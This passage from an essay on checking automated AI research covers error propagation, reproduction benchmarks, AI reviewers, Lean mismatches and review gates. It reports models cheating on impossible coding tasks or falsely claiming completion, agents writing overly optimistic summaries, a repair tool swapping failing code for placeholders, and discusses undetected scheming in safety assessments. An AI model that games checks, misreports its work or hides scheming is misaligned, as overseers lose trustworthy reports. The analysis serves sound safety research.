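### Corrections among software agents

The benefit of delaying a retraction depends on people avoiding irrelevant news and losing interest in old news. Software agents need not do either. A server such as AgentRxiv could remove the reason for delay by showing a notice to every agent that opens a faulty paper, for as long as the server runs. LaCroix and colleagues suggest a similar system for human science, in which a journal or search engine keeps telling everyone about a retraction. They expect it to move the population towards the case in which false beliefs eventually die out.

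However, only agents that look at the original paper will see a notice posted on it. If another paper repeats the claim, an agent that reads only that paper will miss the notice, just as the readers of those 23 papers could not see the fraudulent trial behind them. A complete record of which papers depend on which would solve this, but such records can have gaps. While Agora's link service was faulty, a search for everything built on a wrong result would have missed some of it.

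Somebody also has to make the revisions. Human authors can at least reply when a journal writes to them about a problem. An automated researcher may exist only for the length of its run, which in Anthropic's main experiments was at most 48 hours, so by the time a human replication fails there may be no agent left that is responsible for the work. This need not be a disadvantage, because an operator can assign new agents to re-examine every dependent result, and they have no reputation to protect. Re-examination might take little work where it means rerunning some code, and the system could automatically withdraw the affected results in the meantime. It would also need a way to restore them, since the SIRT2 finding may turn out to have been right.

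Trained models are harder to correct. If a team has trained a model on texts that B's faulty method selected, a notice about the probe doesn't change the model's weights. The team would have to retrain the model on better data or show by other means that the model is honest, and then trace the work it helped produce.

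## Errors that a faster check still misses

Researchers can correct an error only after a check reveals it, and checks never reveal some errors. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research will contain dangerous errors of this kind. If they are right, shortening verification latency would do little to help with those errors, because a check that misses an error will usually miss it no matter when it is run.

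### Late errors and missed errors

A short calculation shows when speed matters more than detection. Suppose that a wrong result gains one affected result per building interval until someone finds the error or people stop using the result. Let p be the detection probability, L the verification latency and H the time that a missed error stays in use. The expected number of affected results is then

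(pL + (1 − p)H) ÷ building interval

Here pL is the contribution of errors that the check catches and (1 − p)H the contribution of errors that it misses.

In an invented example, an automated laboratory has a building interval of one day. Its check takes a week and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error stays in use for a year. An error then affects about 79 results on average. If the check took one day, the average would fall only to 74. Adding a second check that caught 80% of the errors missed by the first would reduce it to 21, even if both still took a week.

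In a slow human field, by contrast, reducing latency helps more than adding the second check. With a building interval of four years, a latency of 14 years and missed errors that stay in use for 20 years, the expected number is 3.8. Cutting the latency to two years lowers it to 1.4, while adding the second check lowers it only to about 3.6.

Errors that a check catches late do more total damage than errors it misses when L/H is greater than (1 − p)/p, where L is the check's latency, H is how long a missed error stays in use, and p is the fraction of errors the check catches. For a check that catches 80% of errors, this means a latency longer than a quarter of H. Speeding up a check therefore brings diminishing returns, because the errors it misses come to account for nearly all the remaining damage. Branching would make missed errors matter even more, because the set of results they affect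 has longer to grow.

### Shared blind spots

The second check in the laboratory helped so much because its misses were independent of the first check's. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors together miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, but still miss 20% if they miss the same errors.

Most real pairs of checks probably fall somewhere between missing exactly the same errors and missing errors independently. Suppose that 15% of errors are invisible to every available AI reviewer, and that each reviewer independently misses about 6% of the rest. One reviewer then misses about 20% of all errors, two together miss 15.3%, and ten together miss 15%. If the reviewers were fully independent and each missed 20%, ten together would miss about one error in ten million. Testing reviewers one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each would miss 20% either way. To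 measure it, someone has to give several reviewers the same errors and count how many they all miss.

### Why alignment research may hide its errors

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps establish that the next one is safe. They argue that the plan could fail even if the systems doing the research are not sabotaging it.

1. Before deploying a new system, its developer needs an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the system is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
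2. The assessment involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the scores reveal about real behaviour.
3. Training rewards AI systems for research that people approve of. Any errors that remain are therefore mostly ones that people don't notice.
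4. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test and so give away its purpose to the model taking it.
5. Copies of a model share weights and training data, so their errors are likely to coincide.
6. Even if every individual result is correct, the assessment will be wrong if it counts overlapping evidence as independent.
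7. In most fields, later work eventually exposes errors of judgement. In alignment, the developer may deploy a dangerous system before that happens.

Premise 2 concerns tasks where people are confident but wrong, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. It does not cover every vague task. People would struggle to write down a rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but they can reliably tell.

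Premise 3 is true almost by definition, but it doesn't by itself show that training does harm. Suppose a body of research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80, and training removes 70 of those. Reviewers would then catch only a third of the remaining errors instead of 80%, but they would still miss the same 20, so the research has improved. Training does harm only if it also creates new persuasive errors or if people take the lack of visible errors as a sign that there are few hidden ones, and both seem plausible.

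There is little direct evidence, partly because nobody can count errors that everyone has missed. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but people caught it in these cases. Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons for premise 5 but don't measure how often AI researchers make the same mistake.

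An example from Bowkis and colleagues shows the danger in premise 6. They imagine ten reassuring papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the ten papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

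The argument is mainly about detecting errors, but timing also matters because premise 7 describes a race between deployment and the discovery of an error. A developer who waited longer might avoid some of the harm, but only if later work could expose the error without deploying the system, which premises 2 to 6 make less likely.

### Replies to the argument

One published reply is that people already give less weight to sources they don't fully trust. Millions of AI-written papers might therefore change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence.

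This works if readers discount the papers in the right way. A developer who allows for a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong will correctly put the chance of scheming at 9%. But one who counts each paper as half a paper will put it at 3% after ten papers and 0.1% after twenty. A general distrust of AI research can therefore delay false confidence but not prevent it, because enough papers will outweigh any fixed discount.

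Another reply comes from safety testing of physical AI systems, where engineers measure how many of the relevant situations their tests have covered. This replaces part of a vague judgement with a count. It does not solve the problem of overlapping evidence, and a system might still behave differently because it is being tested.

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith is more optimistic because he thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research as they evaluate other sciences. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge them. The first tries to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. The second, normal science, takes more judgement, but experiments and mathematics constrain it, and scientists have a good record of reaching agreement. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the far future, where people can do little except think and argue,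 and their record is much weaker.

Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science. This research has some advantages over biology or neuroscience, since researchers can run experiments at computer speed and have much better access to a model's internals than to a living brain.

He also points out that people can evaluate the process behind a result as well as the result. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. For AI systems, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will do well on problems too hard for them to check.

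Researchers can test these evaluation methods too. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and seeing whether help from AI improves their judgement. Another experiment would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities could use the model to reproduce them.

Such experiments would measure detection probability, which the debate needs. But their results might not carry over to the errors that matter most, because planted mistakes are ones somebody has already thought of, and nobody can confirm that a method still works on problems that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues add that even routine experiments involve judgement, for example about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did. Carlsmith accepts part of this. He expects that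 combining varied evidence into a safety assessment will always be partly conceptual, and he doubts that a crowd of untrained people could evaluate new string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them.

### When checking is easier than producing

Neither side disputes that many results are much easier to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take enormous effort, but multiplying them to check the answer takes almost none. Ding and colleagues point out that some of AI's clearest successes in research depend on this difference. AlphaTensor, for example, searches for faster ways to multiply matrices and accepts only those that are algebraically valid. Such a system can make any number of mistakes during the search without accepting a wrong answer.

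Checking is closer in difficulty to the original research when the claim is that something never happens. One transcript can establish that a model sometimes lies, but establishing that it never lies requires ruling out every situation in which it might. If the model passes 3,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 situations like those tested, but we can't extend that estimate to situations of a different kind. Safety claims are often of this sort, so checking them can be as hard as the original research.

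Even a physical experiment may not give a clear answer. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that was reported to have made dozens of new inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

### Agents that reproduce papers

Automation has made one kind of checking much faster. In summer 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face helped organise a mass reproduction of papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. The median wait for a replication in human science was roughly 14 years, although those replications usually collected new data.

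An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Missing original materials or the size of the full experiment limited some attempts. Hugging Face told participants to use small-scale stand-ins only when the real experiment was unavailable or infeasible, and to label them clearly.

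Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, about one in nine of those examined. The rate must be at least as high among papers that more than one team examined. So the agents' errors don't always coincide, which counts against the most pessimistic version of premise 5. But the conflicts don't show how often the teams agreed on a wrong result.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested agents under more controlled conditions. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, and fixed in advance one result from each for the agents to reproduce. Four agents each attempted every paper once. A separate language model graded the attempts from logs and outputs rather than from the agents' reports, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

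| What the original team had released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| Data only, so the agent had to write the code | 15% |

The agents still had computing time left when they failed, having used on average only 29% of their budget. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. People also find it hard to reproduce papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the original code, though the papers and the time available were different.

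None of the four agents used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and stronger models might do better. But *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten configurations of leading agents on 93 tasks across 12 research areas and found a similar pattern. The best configuration earned 59% of the available partial credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the results. The agents often built plausible models and ran simulations, but did worst at validating the output.

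Agents do better when they have complete materials and only have to re-run them. Salunkhe and colleagues say that recent models have nearly mastered one benchmark of this kind, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports success in another field with the original data and code. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports that Claude sped up the setup and debugging of experiments from three fields, but people still had to judge whether the results supported the same scientific conclusions.

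At success rates like those in RECLAIM, an agent's failure to reproduce a paper is only weak evidence that the paper is wrong. Suppose 10% of papers are wrong, and an agent reproduces 41% of sound papers and 5% of wrong ones. A success lowers the chance that the paper is wrong from 10% to about 1%. A failure raises it only to about 15%, because the agent also fails on most sound papers. Agents like these can quickly confirm some good results, but a person or a much better agent still has to investigate each failure to find the bad ones.

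### AI reviewers and two unpublished questions

AI reviewers can read far more papers than people can, but their verdicts depend heavily on the model used. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study in which AI reviewers gave a set of machine-written papers 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. In another, changing the judging model raised the share of machine-written papers judged comparable to human work from 14% to 82%.

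A third study they cite tested 45 manuscripts from six automated research systems. An automated review accepted ten, but 59% of the human reviews of those ten identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

Some of these errors are hard to find from the manuscript alone. Mo describes an evaluation of two automated research systems that chose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused measures of success, or picked the best result after the fact. The evaluators needed the code and the logs of the whole process to find these problems.

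Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that human peer review is a weak standard of comparison. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore used reviewers who knew the subject unusually well. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers who had written those submissions to grade the results. One question was about how a language model's personas are structured and controlled, and the other was about how to detect a change in the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 in model credits for each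 question, plus computing power for experiments.

The agents handled the engineering with almost no help, but the human reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success, then concluded that no such signal could work. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, so the exact scores are less informative than the flaws they described.

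The agents' own AI reviewer identified many of the same flaws. It objected, for example, that negative results from six hand-designed statistics did not rule out an advantage. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

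In these two cases, a fast check found important errors, but the work still failed. The AI reviews listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. Finding errors helps only if whoever receives the criticism can tell which parts matter.

The experiment can't show how accurate the AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same two verdicts. A proper test would also need good papers.

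### A correct check of a different claim

An accurate check can also miss an error if it tests something other than the claim. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish the claim in a paper, the artefact that someone runs, and the verdict that comes back. The artefact might be a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. A good tool makes the verdict reliable for the artefact, but it can't show that the artefact matches the claim.

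The mismatch between a formal statement and the original can be tiny. Eigner and colleagues describe examples that Bastounis and others collected from mathematics, including a Lean formalisation that used m + 5 derivatives in an estimate where the original had m + 4. Another problem comes from Lean's convention that the greatest lower bound of an empty set is zero. In ordinary mathematics that bound is not a real number, so a formal proof can seem to establish a real value where none exists. Changing "odd" to "prime" also produces a different statement that Lean accepts.

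Repeated attempts can make mismatches more likely. If an AI system keeps revising a translation until Lean accepts it, any change that makes the proof easier helps it pass, including a change to the theorem. The same problem occurs in statistics when a script drops a few participants or uses a different test from the one the paper reports.

Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts had Lean formalisations. Someone still has to compare each formalisation with the manuscript's claim. According to Eigner and colleagues, Bastounis and others proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a formal translation is faithful. That result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't mean that most translations are wrong or that software can't find many of the mistakes.

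Agreement between AI systems is poor evidence here, because two systems can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Eigner and colleagues recommend fixing the wording of the claim before any tool runs, and having each tool translate it independently. They also suggest changing one assumption at a time. If the proof still passes without an assumption that should be essential, it probably proves something other than the intended claim. People would make the final choice between different readings of a claim. These steps should catch some shared errors, but the framework's only trial so far is a small example with two claims.

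### A test of stronger verifiers

In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested a version of the idea that stricter checks should help if missed errors matter so much. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The tasks were to find good rules for scheduling factory jobs and for deciding which computing tasks vehicles should send to roadside equipment.

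In each of 100 trials per task, a language model proposed 20 rules and a random generator proposed another 20. The team passed both sets through weak, standard and strict verifiers. Each verifier selected the passing rule with the best training score, and the team scored that rule once on new data. To measure the verifiers' strength, the team also ran them on a separate set of test rules.

| Task and measure | Weak | Standard | Strict |
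|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, test rules rejected | 0% | 1.7% | 10.9% |
| Scheduling, language model's advantage over random | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Vehicles, test rules rejected | 34.8% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Vehicles, language model's advantage over random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The increase in the scheduling task was not statistically significant (the figures leave out two trials with unworkable schedules). In the vehicle task, the language model's advantage was significantly smaller with the strict verifier. In a later, unplanned analysis, combining the language model's proposals with the random ones significantly improved the scheduling results, which suggests that the model's own proposals were too narrow.

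This is weak evidence against better checking in general. In the vehicle task, the strict verifier rejected only four more of the 310 test rules than the weak one did, and the weak and standard verifiers nearly always selected the same rule. The language model was also tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters. Because the main measure was the difference between the model's rules and random ones, a stricter verifier that improved both equally would appear to have no effect.

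The experiment also measured the quality of the best rule found, not the number of wrong results that got through. A worst-case stress test can reject a rule that performs well on average, which makes the discovery look worse even when the test works correctly. The experiment does show that adding checks may not improve the output if they reject few of the candidates that would otherwise win.

### Which research tasks depend on lag, detection or both

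Whether lag or detection matters more depends on the task and the check. The table sorts some common cases by which of the two currently seems to limit the damage most. The sorting is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured p, L and H for all of these tasks.

| Research task | Usual check | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Making a new material from a simple recipe | Other laboratories make and test samples | Lag |
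| Computing a result with released code and data | Rerun | Lag, for errors that change the numbers |
| Developing a machine learning method without releasing code | Reimplementation | Both |
| Writing a long informal proof | Expert reading | Both |
| Writing a formal proof | Lean, plus a comparison with the original claim | Detection |
| Improving a benchmark score | Automatic scoring | Detection |
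| Assessing whether an advanced AI system is safe | Expert judgement of combined evidence | Detection |

Lag matters most when an available check would probably reveal the error, but the check is slow or nobody gets round to doing it. LK-99 might have been such a case if fewer laboratories had tried to make it.

Speed and reliability both matter when checks are slow and unreliable. More readers might have found the gap in Kempe's proof sooner, but only if at least one of them noticed what the others had missed. Similarly, agents can attempt reimplementations quickly, but they often fail, which leaves people with a long list of papers to investigate.

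Agents working on a benchmark can check their scores almost immediately. When Anthropic's agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, only related tests showed how little the gains carried over, so scoring that benchmark faster would not have helped.

A better check can also move a task from one group to another. In the probe example, the error was hard to detect until someone thought to test the probe on lies told outside role-play. After that, the remaining damage depended on how soon they ran the test. Safety assessments will be harder to move. Researchers can turn parts of them into experiments, but someone still has to decide whether the experiments cover the situations that matter and how much their results overlap.

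## Pipelines that hold results back until they are checked

When a check would probably find an error but usually comes too late, a laboratory can forbid anyone to build on a result until the result has passed the check. Such a gate reduces the lag ratio to zero for every error the check can catch. But sound results have to wait too, so a laboratory may prefer to check less or produce less. The table compares a strict gate with four alternatives.

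| Design | What enters | What the check covers | What others may build on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on every result | All new results | Every result | Results that passed | A queue forms if checking capacity is short |
| Limit on unchecked steps | Results with few enough unchecked results beneath them | The oldest unchecked results, once a chain reaches the limit | Any result in a chain below the limit | One wrong result can still have many direct dependents |
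| Slower production | Only as many results as the checkers can handle | Every result | Results that passed | The laboratory gives up some of its speed |
| Priority | All new results | Results with the most work waiting on them, then the rest | Results that passed | Less popular results may wait indefinitely |
| Random sampling | All new results | A random share | Everything, or every batch whose sample passed | Many wrong results escape the check |

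None of these designs stops an error that the check itself misses.

### The queue in front of a gate

Suppose automated researchers produce 100 results a day and their laboratory can check 80. The backlog grows by 20 a day, so after 30 days 600 results are waiting. A new result then waits 600 ÷ 80 = 7.5 days to be checked. After a year the wait is about three months.

The delay applies to every step of a chain. If each result takes a day to produce and 7.5 days to clear, ten results that build on one another take 85 days instead of ten.

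Capacity for exactly 100 checks a day would not solve the problem, because results arrive unevenly and some checks take longer than others. Checkers who have nothing to do on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon. In the simplest model of a random queue, results arrive independently at an average rate of λ a day, and one checker, whose checks vary randomly in length, can clear an average of μ a day. The average time from arrival to clearance is

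1 / (μ − λ)

Halving the spare checking capacity doubles the average delay. With capacity for 100 checks a day, the delay is 0.02 days at 50 arrivals a day, 0.2 days at 95 and a full day at 99. At 100 arrivals a day, the queue has no stable average length.

Bursts make the wait longer. A standard approximation for the time before a check begins is

ρ / (1 − ρ) × (a² + s²) / 2 × τ

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use and τ is the average length of a check. The irregularity of arrivals, a, is the standard deviation of the time between them divided by its mean, and s is the same ratio for the length of checks. In the simplest queue both equal one. If agents tend to finish their work in bursts, so that a is three while s stays at one, the wait is five times as long, rising from 0.19 to 0.95 days at 95 results a day. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts at once is an extreme example of a burst.

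*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines "verification pressure" as the number of claims per unit of time, multiplied by the effort needed to check each one and divided by the checking capacity. When the pressure is above one, a community can check only some of its claims. The laboratory with 100 results and 80 checks has a pressure of 1.25. For a gate, even a pressure slightly below one causes problems, as the difference between 95 and 99 arrivals shows.

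When a laboratory has no spare capacity for checking results, there is pressure to bypass the check. People waiting in the queue notice the delay but not the errors that the check would have stopped. The laboratory could shorten the queue by hiring more checkers or slowing production, but both are visible sacrifices. Making the check less thorough or letting some results skip it would also clear the queue, with no obvious downside.

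### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

At many software companies, a colleague must review each change before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed changes, from January 2024 to April 2026.

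Output per developer roughly doubled. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

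By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number without one roughly quadrupled. Careful review therefore grew about as fast as the staff who could do it, and most of the additional pull requests did not get it.

Waiting times fit this account. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from start to finish, and this figure later fell. For changes that received a written human comment, the same measure rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by routing work around careful human review rather than by reviewing faster.

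The bypass did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. People who submitted AI-written changes opened more pull requests for bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more for new features, and the difference was not significant. The AI reviewers may have been good enough, or the human reviews they replaced may have caught little. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. A laboratory that bypassed its gate would probably get less warning of errors, because faulty code tends to break something eventually, while a wrong research result may cause no visible failure.

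He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to track the depth of review alongside output. The same advice would suit a laboratory that holds results back for review. If it announces its exceptions, later users can at least see which results nobody has checked.

### Gates inside research agents

Software can greatly speed up the checks that results must pass before they are used. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that requires evidence before an AI research agent can report success.

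1. Before running any code, the agent writes a contract that names the run, the files it will produce and the measurements that will count as success.
2. Three AI agents review the contract. The approval gate rejects it if a field is missing or contains a placeholder, or if the reviewers don't all approve.
3. The agent runs the code.
4. The verification gate looks up the run in MLflow, a tool that records machine learning experiments. It confirms that the run finished and that every promised file exists. If the contract requires it, the gate also checks that the measurements fall within the agreed range.
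5. Only a result that passes enters the report. Otherwise the system returns the task to the stage that needs repair, with at most two retries per stage.

Chen tried the system on eight small tasks, such as training an image model on part of a dataset. Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight but had the required evidence for none, even though it was told to criticise its own work. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth. The gates increased the total time by about 8%, from 24 to 26 minutes.

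The comparison somewhat overstates the gates' benefit. The system without gates did not have to record evidence in MLflow, so a missing record doesn't prove that a task failed. Chen also reports a 25% false-claim rate for a version with only the verification gate, because two of its eight tasks failed verification. But the gate had blocked both claims, so neither would have reached a reader. The approval gate's actual benefit was that it caught faulty contracts before the agent wasted time on them, but it also blocked a task that the version without it had completed with full evidence.

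The experiment ran each of eight tasks once, on a single older model, so it is too small to give a reliable error rate. The gate also checks only that evidence exists. The probe in result A would pass because its run finished, its files exist and its accuracy is in range. Chen did not test chains of results, but suggests that future versions start each phase only after the evidence from the previous one has passed.

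An AI evaluator that reads the experiment itself can catch more. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) attempted four machine learning projects with a team of AI agents. Separate agents generated the idea, planned the experiments, evaluated the output and outlined the paper, while Claude Code wrote the code and the text. Three projects failed, and the fourth led to a paper at a conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

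One failed project was meant to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a method for planning several moves ahead. The program completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour, so the coding agent replaced the planning method with a simpler one. The evaluating agent noticed the change, and also noticed that the new system and the baseline both had perfect safety scores, so the test could not distinguish them.

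In another project, the agents rebuilt an existing system for comparison, but their version performed 95% below the original's established level. The program had been giving it rewards of zero, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The evaluating agent concluded that the comparison was invalid.

In both cases the check prevented an unsupported claim, but only after the agents had run the experiment. Experts had warned that the planning project would need a lot of computation, and the agents did not address this in their plan.

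For the successful project, Trehan and Chopra cut the evaluation to two checkpoints to meet the conference deadline. They faced the same pressure as the software company, on a much smaller scale. The agents did not flag some faulty output, and a person had to find it.

The evaluators sometimes missed failures because they relied on the coding agent's summaries, which tended to be too optimistic. Trehan and Chopra recommend that evaluators read the raw logs, and that agents write code and run it as separate tasks so the code can be checked before it runs. They did not compare the pipeline with and without each check, so we can't tell from the four projects how much each check helped.

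Proof assistants are the clearest example of a check that can keep up with automated research. A library of formal mathematics can admit only theorems whose proofs pass a proof assistant such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle. How fast people or AI systems write proofs then makes little difference to the library's reliability. Ding and colleagues describe systems that repeatedly invent conjectures and try to prove them, using a proof assistant to check each proof. They also mention FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator tests each one, and Eureka, which keeps AI-written training code only if it measurably improves the trained system.

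Lean also lets users build on a theorem before proving it. They put a marked placeholder where the proof is missing, and Lean can then report whether a later theorem relies on a placeholder.

### Checking less or producing less

Most research has no checker as fast as Lean, and a laboratory may be unable to check everything. It can then let researchers build on unchecked results but limit how many can be chained together. With the 5% error rate used earlier and a limit of four, the newest result in a chain is sound at least 81% of the time, provided that the checks on the earlier results it rests on worked. If the checkers fall behind, chains reach the limit and can't grow until more results are checked, so the rule stops further building when the backlog becomes dangerous.

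Limiting the length of a chain of unchecked results does not limit how many results can depend on each one. If every result gains ten direct dependents, a wrong result can affect 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 others before any chain contains more than four unchecked results. The laboratory would also need to limit how many results can rest on any unchecked one.

A laboratory can also slow production, and it loses fewer usable results than the size of the cut suggests. Suppose the laboratory that can check 80 results a day reduces its output from 100 a day to 76. In the simplest random queue, a result then takes a quarter of a day on average to clear. The laboratory produces 24% fewer results, but it could have checked only 80 a day anyway, so it loses four usable results a day.

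Without a limit on submissions, reviewers have less time for each result. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if researchers write k times as many manuscripts and reviewing capacity stays the same, the average effort available for each falls to about 1/k of what it was. It describes a platform whose policy already allows limits on excessive submissions.

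However, the number of manuscripts is a crude measure of how much checking they require. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that a brief AI answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. A limit on the expected hours of checking would therefore work better than a limit on the number of results. Either limit is hard to maintain if competing laboratories keep producing at full speed.

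If output stays above capacity, the order in which the laboratory checks results matters. Suppose ten results each have 20 projects waiting to use them, and 90 results have one project each. If every result passes, checking 80 at random would let 80% of the waiting projects proceed. Checking the ten popular results and 70 of the others would let 93% proceed. In NVIDIA's Agora experiment, 232 of 1,703 contributions set a new best score, so checking those alone would have taken about a seventh of the effort of checking them all.

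Prioritizing results changes which ones wait but does not shorten the backlog, which still grows by 20 a day. Some unpopular results would never reach the front of the queue, and one might be important. Agents could also learn to register fake follow-up projects to move their own results forward.

Random sampling needs the least checking capacity. Suppose 50 of 1,000 results are wrong, and the laboratory checks 100 at random and catches every error in those it checks. On average it finds five errors and lets 45 through. But it also learns that roughly 5% of its results are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. It gets no such estimate when people choose which results to check, because they tend to pick ones that look interesting or suspicious.

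The laboratory could also hold results in batches of 100, check a sample of 20 from each batch, and release the batch only if all 20 pass. A batch with one wrong result would get through 80% of the time. A batch in which a common fault had spoiled 30 results would get through less than one time in a thousand. Sampling would therefore be a good way to detect a widespread fault, such as AgentRxiv's repair tool replacing failing code with placeholders, but a poor way to find a single flawed probe.

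### A community verification layer

All these designs need someone to do the checking. In October 2026, *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* proposed a shared system to record checks that researchers already do. People test a lemma, run someone's code or find an unfair comparison while they read, and then leave what they learned in private notes. The system would attach each check to a particular claim in a particular version of a paper.

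Each record would state how deep the check went, on a scale with eight levels.

| Level | What the contributor has done |
|---|---|
| 0 | Noted what the work is relevant to |
| 1 | Summarised its claims, assumptions and limits |
| 2 | Checked one component, such as a proof step or a citation |
| 3 | Audited a substantial part of the method or proof |
| 4 | Run the supplied code or inspected the data |
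| 5 | Reproduced the results with much the same data and procedure |
| 6 | Tested the finding with independent evidence |
| 7 | Used or extended the result successfully |

The levels keep many brief endorsements from outweighing one detailed audit. Contributors would record their judgement before seeing anyone else's, because experiments in other areas show that visible opinions influence later ones. The organisers would privately verify the identity of contributors, who could use a stable pseudonym in public. Other researchers could cite a check, so the person who did it would get credit.

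The system would also suggest what to check next. The proposed priority score is

(fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × expected gain) ÷ expected cost

Fit is how well the contributor's skills suit the task, and independence is lower if the contributor shares a laboratory, model or code with the original team. If both are 1, the first replication of a widely used probe might have an uncertainty of 0.5, a value of 10, a neglectedness of 1 and an expected gain of 0.8, and take 20 hours, for a score of 0.2. Another quick reading of a popular paper might have an uncertainty of 0.2, a value of 10, a neglectedness of 0.2 and an expected gain of 0.1, and take one hour, for a score of 0.04. The replication would come first although it takes 20 times as long. These numbers are invented. Under the proposal, pilot projects would be used to estimate the real ones and test whether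 the ranking works.

The proposed layer would not stop anyone from using an unchecked paper, but its levels would supply the stated check that a gate needs. For example, a laboratory could prohibit using a probe to select training data until the probe has reached level 6. The layer would also give the PhD students who fail to replicate a result somewhere to report the failure, so that evidence from several independent failures could accumulate.

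One objection the proposal addresses is that a flood of poor papers could overwhelm the system, and that even the label "unverified" might lend them some legitimacy. The proposal would admit papers to the record after a basic screening, without promising them expert attention, and would state plainly when no qualified person has evaluated them. Another objection is that one scale can't suit every science, so the proposal would let each field define its own standards of evidence.

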